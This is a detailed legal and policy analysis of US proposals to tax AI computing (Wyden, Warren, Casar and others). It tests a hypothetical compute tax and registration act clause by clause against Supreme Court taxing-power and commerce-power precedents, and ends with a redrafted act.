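Yang's plan has a problem of scale. Individual income taxes raised $2.6 trillion in 2025, while Wyden's staff expect the hyperscalers to spend about $700 billion on data centers in 2026. Even a tax equal to all of that spending would replace only about a quarter of individual income tax revenue.

| Proposal | Base | Rate | Payer | Main purpose | Status |
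|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wyden | Data center receipts | Low single digits | Operators | Help for people AI harms economically | White paper in August, further package in October |
| Warren | Data center energy | Not stated | Data center companies | Health care, education, jobs | Op-ed in May |
| Salinas | Data center electricity | 1 cent per kWh | Not stated | Public lands, housing, cleanup, infrastructure | Bill introduced in August |
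| Casar | Tokens or AI revenue | 2% or 3% at first | Large AI companies | Public jobs, slower job loss | Bill referred to two House committees |
| Yang | Computing power | Not stated | Not settled | Universal basic income | Public statements |
| Johnson | Computing power | Not stated | Not settled | Slower automation | Public statements |

### Taxing hardware or taxing its use

These proposals tax different things. Korinek and Lockwood distinguish a company's stock of computing hardware from the flow of services the hardware produces, such as tokens or images. A tax on the hardware is a tax on capital, so it discourages companies from building the data centers that later users would need. In a shorter piece for Brookings, they compare a hardware tax to taxing steel during the industrial revolution.

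A tax on the flow of AI computing works like a sales tax when the buyer is a consumer. Korinek and Lockwood would exempt business purchases, because taxing them raises the cost of making other things. They treat hardware taxes as a second choice for now, one that would become central only if AI systems came to absorb much of the economy's output for their own purposes.

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, also favor taxing tokens at the point of sale. They admit that operations may be easier to audit than tokens, but argue that a FLOP tax is based on the wrong quantity. If a provider halves the operations needed to generate 1,000 tokens, its customers still get just as much for their money. Its FLOP tax would fall by half, while a token tax would stay the same.

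A tax on training operations fits neither category neatly. It falls on a flow, but training a model is an investment, like building a factory, so the tax has much the same drawbacks as a tax on hardware. This objection is strong if the aim is revenue but weaker if the aim is safety. Faivre and Cen argue that a tax should fall close to training when the harm comes from a large model's existence and is hard to reverse. A token tax would miss a developer that trained a dangerous model and sold no access to it. Faivre and Cen also warn that compute thresholds are "brittle", because developers can restructure their work to stay below them.

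### The critics' figures

Adam Michel (2026) criticized Wyden's plan in *Senator Wyden’s AI Tax Could Push Data Center Tax Rates Above 100*, from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Michel used a model of a stand-alone data center with $220 million in revenue and a pre-tax profit of $33 million, or 15%. A 3% tax on receipts would take $6.6 million, a fifth of the profit. The center's total taxes would rise from 24% to 44% of profit in Charlotte, North Carolina, and from 80% to 100% in Santa Clara County, California.

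Michel's arithmetic is right, but Santa Clara is an extreme case, and most of the existing burden there comes from property and electricity taxes. Businesses can normally deduct excise taxes from their taxable income, which at the 21% federal corporate rate would cut the added burden from 20% of profit to about 16%. Michel also assumes that the operator cannot raise its prices, which is doubtful if demand is as strong as Wyden's staff believe.

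His more general point, that a tax on receipts falls most heavily on the least profitable companies, is harder to answer. The Tax Foundation, a think tank that favors taxing profits, makes the same objection. According to Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson (2026), in *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment*, a 4% receipts tax could equal 40% of one firm's net income and 200% of another's, which corresponds to profit margins of 10% and 2%. Wyden's staff reply that hyperscalers would pay most of the tax and that small local operators would be exempt, but that exemption would not help a large operator with thin margins.

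Lautz and his co-authors also warn that the tax would push data centers abroad. The staff leave the question of foreign data centers for further study, and suggest that barriers other than tax may keep many data centers in the United States. A token tax avoids part of this problem because it can apply where the customer is, but it does nothing to keep training in the United States.

The Tax Foundation economists are also skeptical of a July bill by Senator Mark Warner of Virginia that would stop companies from immediately deducting the full cost of equipment in AI data centers. They estimate that the bill would raise $29.9 billion over ten years but lose revenue from 2034, because companies would take the same deductions later.

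The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, questions whether there is a problem to solve. In *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, it calculates that labor's share of income, now about 57%, would have to fall by five percentage points in a single year before tax revenue declined. That share has fallen by about 0.1% a year over the past 73 years. ITIF also estimates that at most 8% of jobs are at high risk of automation. The slow historical decline in labor's share is weak evidence, because supporters of the tax expect AI to be unlike earlier technologies. Revenue could also grow and still fall short if many more people needed unemployment benefits.

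Serena Booth, a computer scientist who supports Casar's bill, argues that the tax is a hedge that will raise little revenue if the forecasts of mass job loss are wrong. This is true of the part of the rate that rises with unemployment. But the starting rates would apply anyway, and AI companies could sell a great deal without putting many people out of work.

### Deterrence against revenue

Casar has said he wants an AI tax both to slow job loss and to fund a jobs program. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here*, argue that aims like these conflict. A tax that sharply reduces the use of AI shrinks its own base, so a tax that raises a lot of money probably isn't slowing AI much.

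Suppose, using made-up figures, that developers would spend $100 billion a year on training compute without a tax, and that every ten percentage points of tax reduces the amount they buy by $8 billion at pre-tax prices.

| Tax on the cost of compute | Compute bought | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $92 billion | $9.2 billion |
| 50% | $60 billion | $30 billion |
| 62.5% | $50 billion | $31.3 billion |
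| 100% | $20 billion | $20 billion |
| 125% | None | None |

Revenue peaks at the rate that cuts AI training in half, and higher rates reduce both training and revenue. A senator who wanted to fund worker retraining would choose a rate no higher than 62.5%, while someone who thought large training runs were dangerous might prefer 100% or more. Real developers may respond much less or much more than assumed here, and nobody has yet been able to measure their response.

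Gordon and Patel add that the base of a training tax shrinks as training becomes more efficient. This is less certain, because developers may spend the savings on larger models, and Epoch AI's projection of large models through 2030 suggests that the base will grow for some years.

The Harrison Act mostly avoided the conflict because Congress relied on the attached rules, not the one-dollar tax, to control the trade. A low compute levy could work the same way, but only if Congress attached rules to it.

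### Reporting laws and the bills in Congress

The existing rules for AI developers come mainly from the states, which can regulate for safety without a tax. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework, and all covered developers must report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, uses similar thresholds and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. It also creates an office in the state's financial regulator that can charge developers fees.

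In both states the compute threshold determines who must report, not how much anyone owes, so a developer far above it has no reason to calculate its exact compute total. A per-FLOP tax would require that total for every run.

Three bills in Congress would go further. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let officials limit how fast capabilities grow. None had become law by December 4.

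Requiring approval before release and limiting capabilities are much stronger controls than anything in the tax proposals, and sponsors of such controls would need to rely on a power other than the taxing power.

The two sets of proposals could be connected, since a tax could pay for this kind of oversight. Faivre and Cen note that Congress provided at most $10 million in fiscal 2026 for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that evaluates AI models. Salinas's electricity tax would raise that much in about two days. Faivre and Cen also point to tobacco companies, which already pay fees toward their own federal regulation.

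### Levies with records attached

No federal proposal made public by early December 2026 seems to combine a compute levy with registration, as the Harrison Act did for narcotics. Wyden's white paper includes exemptions and detailed rules against avoidance, but it has no register of data centers or developers and no requirement for training logs, order forms or approvals. Operators would presumably file ordinary tax returns. Casar's office describes who would pay and how the government would spend the money, without mentioning registration.

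One federal reporting plan would help measure a possible tax base. In April, the Energy Information Administration announced its first mandatory survey of data centers' energy use, according to *Warren, Hawley Secure Mandatory Energy Use Reporting Requirements for Data Centers* (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). Warren requested the survey, and a month later she proposed taxing the same energy. But the survey itself imposes no tax, and data on electricity use would not show who trained which AI models.

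New York comes closer, because one office there will both receive reports and charge fees. But it is a state office, and its fees are a way to pay for supervision, not a tax on each operation.

The nearest equivalents to the Harrison design are in research papers. Irwin and colleagues want the cloud companies that run AI models to keep records of token use, so that tax officials can compare them with what the AI companies report. These records would serve the same purpose as the druggist's duplicate order form, since a second party would hold a record of the same transaction. If a count could not be verified, the AI company would pay a standard rate for that type of model, and as a last resort auditors would inspect the model itself. They admit that the first two methods do not yet work reliably, so for now officials would need the inspections. For companies that run models on their own machines,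 they suggest research into a registry of advanced chips.

In about 2023, Sammet and Wale wrote a hackathon proposal to tax AI training rather than sales. The tax would be based on a model's parameters multiplied by the amount of its training data, which is close to a tax on training compute. As an illustration, they set the rate so that the model behind ChatGPT would have owed $1 billion, about 200 times their estimate of its training cost. Developers would keep logs for at least a year, open to official inspection, and officials would treat disabling a chip's logging as serious tax evasion.

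The logs would help officials collect the tax, but the tax might raise little money, because Sammet and Wale openly wanted to make large general-purpose models too expensive to train. They also wanted developers to write a risk analysis for each project, with more detail for bigger models. The planned model size and amount of data would help an auditor check the tax owed, but an assessment of the model's dangers would not.

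## A model compute tax and registration act, tested clause by clause

A full statute would probably mix rules that help collect a tax with rules that do not, as Sammet and Wale's proposal did. The hypothetical act below shows which rules Congress could attach to a compute tax if it relied on the taxing power alone.

### The hypothetical act

1. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP pays a special tax of $10,000 a year.
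2. The developer also pays an excise of $1 million for every 10²⁵ FLOP in the run, counted from the first operation. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP owes $50 million.
3. The developer registers with the Treasury and keeps compute records.
4. Nobody may sell advanced AI chips or cloud capacity without an official order form from the buyer.
5. Everyone else who owns such chips or trains a model must register too, even if they owe nothing.
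6. A developer must pass a federal safety test before starting a taxable run.
7. A developer who knowingly fails a federal safety standard pays ten times the excise, or $500 million on the same run.
8. Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP.
9. A developer who complies with every federal safety standard pays no excise.
10. "Bona fide research" is exempt from the excise.

Congress is unlikely to pass all of these rules together, so this section tests each one as if it were the only rule attached to the two taxes.

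The taxes themselves are the easiest part of the act to defend. At the rental price of $2 per chip-hour used earlier, the computing for a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $700 million, so the excise would add about 7%. The special tax works like the firearms dealer tax in *Sonzinsky*, and the excise rises with each unit, like the margarine tax. Neither tax depends on how careful the developer is. The pending distilling case should not affect either one, because the Department of Justice says the lawfulness of the liquor tax itself is undisputed.

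Congress should still be careful about when the excise becomes due. In the silencer case, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas quoted the trial judge in *McNutt*, who had written that a reasonable connection to a tax does not let Congress regulate everything people do before they owe it. If developers owed the excise only on a finished model, they would do months of training before they owed it. Liquor tax attaches as soon as the spirit exists, and a compute excise could attach to each operation as the chips perform it.

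### Is the $10,000 a tax or a fee?

Suppose Congress called the $10,000 a registration fee and gave the money to an office that reviews AI models. A legal opinion on the Medical and Public Health Law Site explains the usual distinction between a user fee and a tax. A user fee pays for a benefit or service the government provides to a particular payer who has done something voluntary, such as applying for it. A tax is an "enforced contribution" to support the government.

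The main cases on user fees concern a 1952 statute that lets federal agencies charge for their services. The Federal Communications Commission used it to charge cable television companies 30 cents a year per subscriber, to recover the whole cost of regulating the industry. In *National Cable Television Assn., Inc. v. United States* (1974), the Supreme Court sent the charge back to the agency, reasoning that a fee must reflect the value of the service to the company paying it, not the public interest that the regulation serves.

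In *FPC v. New England Power Co*, a companion case about electricity regulation, Justice Douglas (1974) added that an agency can charge a fee only when someone has applied for its services or some specific benefit. It cannot use the statute to bill a company for work that mainly benefits the general public. According to the Environmental Law Reporter (1974), the Court had accepted annual fees on cable companies in principle. Justices Marshall and Brennan thought this was inconsistent with the electricity ruling and argued that the statute did not allow any industry-wide assessments.

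These cases limit what an agency may charge under the 1952 statute, not what Congress may tax. They would still matter if Congress let an agency set the amount. If it cost $10,000 to process a registration, the agency could probably recover that from the applicant. But if a safety office cost $100 million a year and the agency split the bill among twenty developers, most of each $5 million payment would pay for protecting the public. The agency would need clearer authority from Congress for that than the statute gives.

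A charge can also have features of both. In *Massachusetts v. United States* (1978), Justice Brennan considered an annual registration tax on civil aircraft. Congress had put the tax in the tax code but designed it to recover the cost of federal aviation programs from the people who used them. Massachusetts objected to paying it on a state aircraft, and the Court ruled against the state. Congress did not need the tax to justify its control of aviation, since it already had authority over the national airspace.

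Congress can enact a compute tax under the taxing power alone. A fee for reviewing AI models depends on whether the government may require the review, and Congress would need another power, such as the commerce power, to require it. Congress could use the tax revenue to hire evaluators, but the tax would not oblige a developer to give them access to its models.

The $10,000 payment is easiest to defend as a tax if Congress sets the amount, the money goes to the Treasury, and officials must register everyone who pays. If officials could turn a developer away, the payment would start to look like the price of a permit, whereas the licenses Chief Justice Chase upheld in the *License Tax Cases* were mere receipts for taxes.

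### Registration and compute records

Compute records would determine how much a developer owes. In the earlier example, 35,000 chips running for 100 days could have performed from 0.9 × 10²⁶ to 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, depending on their utilization. The developer would owe no excise at the lower figure and $15 million at the higher. That gives the government a stronger argument than it had in *Doremus*, where the records could not change anyone's tax bill.

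The government could also punish developers for failing to keep the records. The U.S. Supreme Court said in *United States v. Balint* (1922), which it quoted in *Linder*, that the order-form section "merely uses a criminal penalty to secure recorded evidence" of where the drugs went.

None of the earlier cases required Congress to choose the tax that needs the least paperwork, but a developer could still object that Congress can raise the money with less intrusion. Judge Jones mentioned in *McNutt* that Congress had once considered taxing a distillery's capacity instead of its output, which was supposed to be simpler to collect. A similar tax on a data center's capacity would require counting its chips but not logging what they did. However, it would also tax chips that never train a model, and an annual charge for owning chips might be a direct tax.

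Liquor law already allows the government to demand more than logs. Officials can order locks and seals on distilling equipment, and Kethledge notes that distillers who owe at least $50,000 a year must post a bond. A compute act could likewise require a sealed meter that counts chip-hours, and a bond for the expected tax. The tax on a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would be $50 million, a thousand times the threshold for a distiller's bond, and a startup might go bankrupt before paying it.

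Courts would very probably uphold the registration and record-keeping rules, as long as officials ask only about quantities such as chips, hours, parameters and tokens. Calculating the tax does not require knowing what the model can do. The rules would still stand if the distillers won on Jones's reasoning, because she accepted licensing and record-keeping. They would be at risk only if the Supreme Court required evidence that each rule protects revenue, and the example above, in which the bill could be zero or $15 million, would provide some of that evidence.

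### Order forms for chips and cloud capacity

In *Nigro*, the closest precedent, the U.S. Supreme Court said that a tax on an "elusive subject" may need a prescribed method of sale. A developer would answer that a large data center is not elusive and that chip suppliers already keep invoices. Taft also said that an added restriction must help prevent or detect tax evasion and not be "a fruitless, useless inhibition".

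Cloud computing gives the government a better argument. Suppose a developer divides a run of 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP equally among four cloud companies. The developer owes $16 million, but each company sees only 0.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP and has no reason to think the run is taxable. If every order form carried the buyer's tax number, officials could add up the orders.

The more serious problem is that the act taxes training but requires order forms for the chips used in it, which are untaxed. The liquor rules mentioned in *Dewitt* applied only to the taxed article. The original Harrison Act had a similar gap, and its order forms survived by a single vote. Congress could close the gap with a small excise on each sale of advanced chips or cloud capacity, much as it added a stamp tax on narcotics in 1919.

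With that excise and forms available to any buyer who asks, the rule would probably be valid for large orders. A thousand chips like those in the example would perform about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year, an eighth of the threshold, so requiring a form for orders of that size would catch developers who combine purchases from several suppliers. Requiring a form for every graphics card would be much harder to justify.

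The small excise would help the government defend the act whichever side wins the distilling case. If the Court adopts Jones's stricter reading of "plainly adapted", the government will need a close link between the form and something taxed. Kethledge's more generous test allows any rule that is not unreasonable, but it comes from a case about "goods which are subjected to an internal revenue tax", which untaxed chips are not.

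### Registration of people who owe no tax

Both sides could cite *Nigro*. Taft applied the order-form rule to people who owed no tax, which helps the government. But he was considering the duties of people who sold drugs, and the Harrison Act never made every patient register. *Silencer Shop* is closer, because Judge Hendrix rejected the registration of individual owners whose weapons Congress no longer taxed.

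Watching developers just below the threshold can help officials find those who cross it. But a single chip from the example would take about 8,000 years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, so checking its owner's registration would reveal hardly any unpaid tax.

As drafted, this rule would probably fail. Congress could keep a narrower version by basing it on the uncertainty in measuring compute. If an auditor assumes 30% utilization and calculates 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but the chips achieved 50%, the true figure is 10²⁶ FLOP. Requiring a short return from anyone who trains with more than 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP would therefore help officials find developers who owe the excise.

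The distilling case could move this boundary. The government's petition quotes earlier cases saying that Congress alone decides how necessary a measure is. If the Supreme Court applies that principle broadly to tax rules, Congress could probably require returns from smaller developers too. A ruling based on Jones's opinion would make even the narrower rule more vulnerable, but the utilization figures would still support that rule.

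### A safety test before training

No finished model exists before training starts, so officials would have to examine a smaller pilot model or a written plan. The result would not change the tax, and the developer would owe the same $50 million for a model that could help someone build a weapon as for a harmless model of the same size.

The government's best argument comes from the liquor laws, which also require approval in advance. A distiller needs a permit before starting, and the Treasury can regulate a distillery's location and construction. But Congress told officials to use that last power to make inspection easier and give "adequate security to the revenue". They don't decide whether the whiskey is safe to drink. A safety test is closer to the direct control of medical practice that McReynolds warned against in *Linder*, although that warning was dictum.

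McReynolds condemned only rules that served *solely* to achieve something reserved to the states, so the government might defend the test by pointing to a small revenue purpose. Officials could require a short trial run to measure utilization and check that the meter works, making the later tax bill more accurate. That purpose would justify calibrating the equipment, but not refusing permission because of what the model might do.

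A safety test requirement would therefore probably be invalid if it rested on the taxing power alone. Even a complete government victory in the distilling case is unlikely to save it, because the Department of Justice's standard is whether obeying a rule makes a tax easier to collect, and passing a test for dangerous abilities does not.

### Ten times the tax for failing a safety standard

*Constantine* is the closest case, since every liquor retailer owed the ordinary $25 tax but only lawbreakers owed the extra $1,000. The model act also adds a charge only for violations, and only for knowing ones. Taft associated such a knowledge requirement with penalties in the *Child Labor Tax Case*. The developer in the example would pay an extra $450 million because it knowingly broke a rule.

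In the government's favor, the surcharge, unlike the child labor tax, rises with the size of the run. The Court has also upheld larger rate differences, including fortyfold for colored margarine and hundredfold for unregistered marijuana buyers. But people could owe those higher rates without breaking any federal rule, while here a developer owes the higher rate only after knowingly violating a standard.

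A court would very probably call the surcharge a penalty, though the ordinary excise should survive if Congress made the two separable. The distilling case should not change this, because it concerns the rules attached to an admittedly valid tax, not what counts as a tax.

Congress could use a different surcharge to protect the revenue, such as an extra 20% on runs without a sealed meter, on the ground that they would cost more to audit. Every developer without a meter would owe it, regardless of fault. The Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *Sanchez* about the cost of detecting secret sales, but the government would need evidence that unmetered runs cost more to audit.

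### A ban above 10²⁷ FLOP

Training a model with 10²⁷ FLOP would incur $100 million in tax, but a ban on larger training runs would raise no revenue. Jones made the same objection to the home distilling ban. Kethledge upheld that ban, but he relied on a long history of hidden stills and on the difficulty of searching houses.

Neither reason applies to very large training runs. The compute tax does not yet exist, so nobody has a history of evading it. The biggest runs should also be the easiest to find. At 40% utilization, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP over 100 days would take about 290,000 chips and, at 1.5 kilowatts per chip, about 430 megawatts of electricity. Congress would have more reason to worry about hidden runs just above 10²⁶ FLOP.

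A court would very probably strike down the ban on training above the limit if it rested only on the taxing power. The government could argue that developers might understate a huge run by spreading it over many sites, and that a ban is easier to enforce than an audit. But those concerns would justify closer metering, not a prohibition on developers who pay in full. The government could win the distilling case and still lose on this ban, because a home distiller can move to other premises, while a developer could not lawfully train above the limit anywhere.

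The distilling case would matter much more for a rule about location. Congress could require taxable runs to take place in registered data centers with sealed meters, just as distillers must use registered premises. If the government wins, that rule should be fairly safe. If the distillers win on Jones's reasoning, courts could still uphold the rule, because any data center could register and then lawfully host training. Until the Supreme Court rules, a cautious drafter would put the meter requirement on the developer and leave location out of the act.

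### A zero rate for compliant developers

If the zero rate means that every compliant developer owes nothing, only noncompliant developers pay, which was the basic design of the child labor tax. The grain tax that the Court rejected in *Hill* had a similar exemption. These similarities weaken the defense that the zero rate works like the tax breaks Congress often gives for conduct it wants to encourage, or like the exemption for a particular class of oil wells that the Court allowed in *Ptasynski*.

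The exemption would also undermine the recordkeeping requirement, because officials would have little tax-related reason to inspect the logs of a developer who owed nothing at any level of compute. *Silencer Shop* shows how a judge might respond. Officials could still check whether the developer qualified for the exemption, but that inspection would be about safety, not the number of operations.

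The zero rate would probably fail as drafted, but a limited credit would be easier to defend. If a developer could subtract $5 million in safety testing costs from its tax, it would still owe $45 million on the example run. Its logs would still determine the bill, and a developer who skipped the tests would pay the ordinary rate. No case discussed here upholds such a credit for a code of conduct, so the credit is less certain to survive than the registration rule. The outcome of the distilling case would probably affect only the record-keeping duties of developers who owe nothing.

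### An exemption for "bona fide research"

A university that trained a model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP would owe $20 million, or nothing if it qualified for the research exemption. Someone would have to decide whether it qualified, as with the Harrison Act's exemption for professional practice.

*Linder* let prosecutors pursue doctors who only pretended to practice medicine, but not those who treated addicts honestly. By analogy, tax officials could investigate whether a developer was really doing research, but they could not decide what good research is. Four imaginary cases show how this might work:

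- A company sets up a nonprofit laboratory, which trains a model with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and licenses it only to the company three weeks later. Officials could treat the research as a sham and collect the $50 million.
- A university trains a large model to test a theory of language learning that most experts think is wrong. Officials would have to allow the exemption, however poor they thought the idea.
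- Safety researchers deliberately train a model to deceive people so that they can study ways to detect it. Officials might consider this reckless, but it is still research.
- A laboratory publishes a four-page paper about a model trained with 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, then uses the model throughout its business. The size of the run would be evidence against it, much as McReynolds treated the enormous prescriptions in *Behrman*. Officials could ask why such a short paper needed so much computing.

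The analogy is limited because Linder faced prison, while a laboratory refused an exemption would face a tax bill. Congress also does not have to exempt research, and if it does, it can define research as narrowly as it likes. *Linder* therefore restricts how officials read a vague exemption more than what Congress can write. But if Congress exempted only research that passed a safety review, the exemption would face the same objection as the grain tax.

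Judging good faith would also be harder than it was in medicine. States licensed doctors, and a court could compare a doctor's conduct with fair medical standards. AI researchers have no license and fewer settled standards, so an official's own opinion of the work could easily influence the decision.

Congress could reduce this risk by making the tax depend on commercial use rather than purpose. A laboratory would pay nothing at first, but the tax would become due, with interest, if anyone sold the model, sold access to it or used it in a business. Officials would then mostly look for contracts and payments.

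The laboratory should still have to keep compute records, just as the 1919 narcotics law exempted doctors from the stamped-package rule only if they kept the required records. Liquor law suggests a standard for doubtful cases. The Treasury may allow distilling alongside another business if it finds that this will not "jeopardize the revenue". Under that standard, officials could refuse a research exemption because the records were too poor to check, but not because they disliked the experiment.

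This version of the exemption should be valid. The distilling case is unlikely to affect it, because that case concerns what Congress may forbid, not how officials should read a tax exemption.

### The verdicts and a redrafted act

The Supreme Court has yet to hear the distilling case, so the last column of the table is a forecast.

| Clause | Closest case | Verdict on the taxing power alone | Possible effect of the distilling case |
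|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 special tax | *Sonzinsky* | Valid | None likely |
| Excise per FLOP | *McCray* | Valid | None likely |
| Registration and records | *Doremus* | Very probably valid | At risk only if the Court demands evidence for each rule |
| Order forms | *Nigro* | Probably valid for large orders if Congress also taxes the sale | A stricter test would require a closer link to the tax |
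| Registration of people who owe nothing | *Silencer Shop* | Probably invalid, except near the threshold | A broad government win could let Congress include smaller developers |
| Safety test | *Linder* | Probably invalid | Little, even if the government wins |
| Tenfold rate | *Constantine* | Very probably invalid | None likely |
| Ban above 10²⁷ FLOP | *McNutt* and *Ream* | Very probably invalid | A government win would help location rules more than a total ban |
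| Zero rate for compliance | *Hill* | Probably invalid | Could affect the records of developers who owe nothing |
| Research exemption | *Linder* | Valid if officials police only shams | None likely |

The redrafted act below keeps the clauses most likely to survive. The original excise was zero on a run just below 10²⁶ FLOP and $10 million on a run just above it. The redraft removes this jump by taxing only the operations above the threshold, and the tax on a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP is still $50 million.

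The redraft would not stop a dangerous run if the developer registered and paid. Congress would have to put any safety test or ban in a separate part of the law that rests on a power other than taxation. That separation would also help the tax survive if a court struck down the test or ban, which the grain tax in *Hill* did not.

1. **Special tax.** Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP pays $10,000 a year to the Treasury. Officials must register everyone who pays and files a complete return.
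2. **Excise.** The developer owes $1.25 million for each 10²⁵ FLOP above 10²⁶, and the tax attaches to each operation as the chips perform it.
3. **Records and security.** The developer keeps logs of chips, hours, parameters and tokens, uses a sealed meter, and posts a bond for the expected tax. Treasury staff may inspect the records only to assess and collect tax.
4. **Large orders.** A small excise applies to sales of 1,000 or more advanced chips, or the equivalent cloud capacity. The buyer gives the seller an official form with a tax number, and officials issue the form to anyone who asks.
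5. **Runs near the threshold.** A developer who trains with between 6 × 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP files a short return and keeps the logs, but owes no tax.
6. **Research.** A nonprofit laboratory pays no excise on a research model while it keeps compute records and nobody uses the model commercially. If someone does, the tax becomes due with interest.
7. **Separability.** If a court strikes down one of the attached rules, the taxes and the other rules remain in force.

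## Commerce power, free speech and other law a compute levy would meet

The commerce power might support the rules that the redrafted act leaves out, such as the safety test and the ban on the largest runs. In 1925, when the Supreme Court decided *Linder*, Congress could not use that power to regulate how a factory treated its workers. The power now supports most federal regulation of business.

### How the commerce power grew

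In *Hammer v. Dagenhart*, which McReynolds cited in *Linder*, the Court treated manufacturing as a local matter. It abandoned that view in *United States v. Darby* (1941). Prosecutors had charged Fred Darby, a Georgia lumber manufacturer, with paying less than the federal minimum wage. Justice Stone wrote for a unanimous Court that Congress could ban interstate shipment of lumber made by underpaid workers, whatever Congress's motive, and could also set their wages directly. He upheld the record-keeping rule as a way of enforcing the wage rule. A record-keeping rule under the commerce power therefore only has to help enforce a valid regulation and needs no connection to revenue.

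A year later, the Court went further in *Wickard v. Filburn*. Roscoe Filburn, an Ohio farmer, had grown more wheat than his federal quota allowed and said the extra was for use on his own farm. The justices upheld the penalty on the extra wheat because many farmers doing the same would together reduce demand in the national wheat market.

Congress relied on this broader power when it replaced the Harrison Act with the Controlled Substances Act of 1970. The new law sorted drugs into five schedules by medical use and potential for abuse. Manufacturers, pharmacists and doctors still had to register, and buyers of the most tightly controlled drugs still needed official order forms. Congress kept much of the Harrison design but dropped the tax, and it added measures that a tax law could hardly have supported, such as production quotas. Congress found that even local drug sales affect the interstate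 drug trade and that officials cannot tell local drugs from those traded between states.

Those findings helped the government in *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), the medical marijuana case. Federal agents had destroyed six plants that California law allowed Diane Monson to grow at home. Six justices ruled for the government, five of them because Congress could reasonably fear that home-grown marijuana would enter the national market. Somin, who thinks the decision was badly wrong, reads it as giving Congress almost unlimited power over "economic activity", meaning the production, distribution and consumption of commodities.

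The commerce power still has limits. In *Lopez*, the Court held that having a gun near a school was not economic activity, and in *United States v. Morrison* (2000) it said the same of violence against women. Judges also consider whether a statute is limited to conduct connected with interstate commerce and whether Congress made findings about that connection. Under the health insurance case, Congress also cannot order people to enter a market.

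### AI training as commerce

A company that trains a model to sell access to it is an easy case for the commerce power. It uses chips that have crossed state or national borders and has customers in every state. The Court held in 1944 that insurance sold across state lines is commerce, so it shouldn't matter that an AI company's customers receive nothing physical. Training is the production stage of that business, and Congress has been able to regulate production for an interstate market since *Darby*.

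Congress could therefore probably require a safety test before a large run, fine developers who fail a standard, or ban runs above 10²⁷ FLOP, as long as it respected other constitutional limits, such as the protection of free speech. Federal officials have already required compute reports without a tax. The revoked executive order that set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law about industrial preparedness.

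In the health insurance case, the objection that the commerce power does not let Congress compel people to engage in commerce succeeded. It has little force here, because a developer has chosen to train a model. It would matter if Congress ordered companies that train no models to build safety tools.

Noncommercial training is a harder case. A bank that trains a model only for its own staff resembles Filburn, since it would otherwise buy AI services from someone else. A university that gives its model away competes with companies that charge. But a hobbyist who trains a small model on one graphics card and never shares it could argue that this isn't economic activity. *Raich* suggests that Congress could include the hobbyist in a broader scheme, though I expect that to be the closest question the statute raises.

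 A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP avoids the problem, because nobody can spend more than $100 million on computing without affecting a market.

The larger risk is that the Court narrows the commerce power. In a 2026 gun case, *United States v. Hemani*, Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that the power originally covered only the buying and selling of goods and services across state lines. If a majority agreed, Congress could still regulate sales of chips and access to models, but it might no longer be able to regulate training inside one state. Somin doubts that the Court will overrule *Raich* soon, since it recently turned down a good opportunity to do so, and the question it agreed to decide in the distilling case concerns only the taxing power.

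### Does Congress have to show which power it used?

A registration requirement that Congress enacted as part of a tax might also be valid under the commerce power. Judges disagree about whether a court may uphold it on that ground if Congress never mentioned commerce.

Government lawyers usually cite *Woods v. Cloyd W. Miller Co.* (1948), in which the Supreme Court said that Congress need not name the power it is using. Congress had limited rents in 1947, after the president had proclaimed the end of hostilities in the Second World War. The justices upheld the limits under the war power because the war had caused the conditions Congress was addressing. They also pointed to legislative history showing that Congress had the war power in mind.

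In the silencer case, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas emphasized the second point. Judge Hendrix cited a 1999 decision in which the Supreme Court refused to consider one power because Congress had explicitly relied on others. He also drew on the partial dissent in *Ardoin*, the machine gun case, where Judge Wiener objected that judges may not substitute a different power for the one Congress invoked. A democratic argument for this view is that a senator who votes for a tax has not necessarily agreed to regulation that will outlive it.

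Hendrix's use of *Woods* is open to question, though. He declined to consider the firearms law's legislative history because it is not law, yet the Court in *Woods* had relied on legislative history to find that Congress was using its war power. The health insurance case is a bigger problem. Congress had been explicit about the commerce power, writing findings that the duty to buy insurance substantially affected interstate commerce, and Roberts still upheld the payment as a tax.

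Drafters of a compute statute can avoid the dispute by invoking both powers. The safety rules would go in a separate title, outside the tax code, with findings about the national market in chips and AI services. Each rule would apply to training "in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce". Congress used similar wording when it rewrote the school gun ban after *Lopez*, and appeals courts have upheld the new version. The wording should appear in every section, because Hendrix counted its absence from the challenged parts of the firearms law against the government.

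The safety title would also need its own inspection power, because the redrafted act reserves compute records for tax purposes.

### Why Congress might still choose a tax

Even if the commerce power supports this much regulation, Congress still has reasons to use a tax. A tax could give a safety agency its own revenue, so the agency wouldn't depend on what Congress gives it each year. Congress could also pass a tax through budget reconciliation, which would avoid a Senate filibuster.

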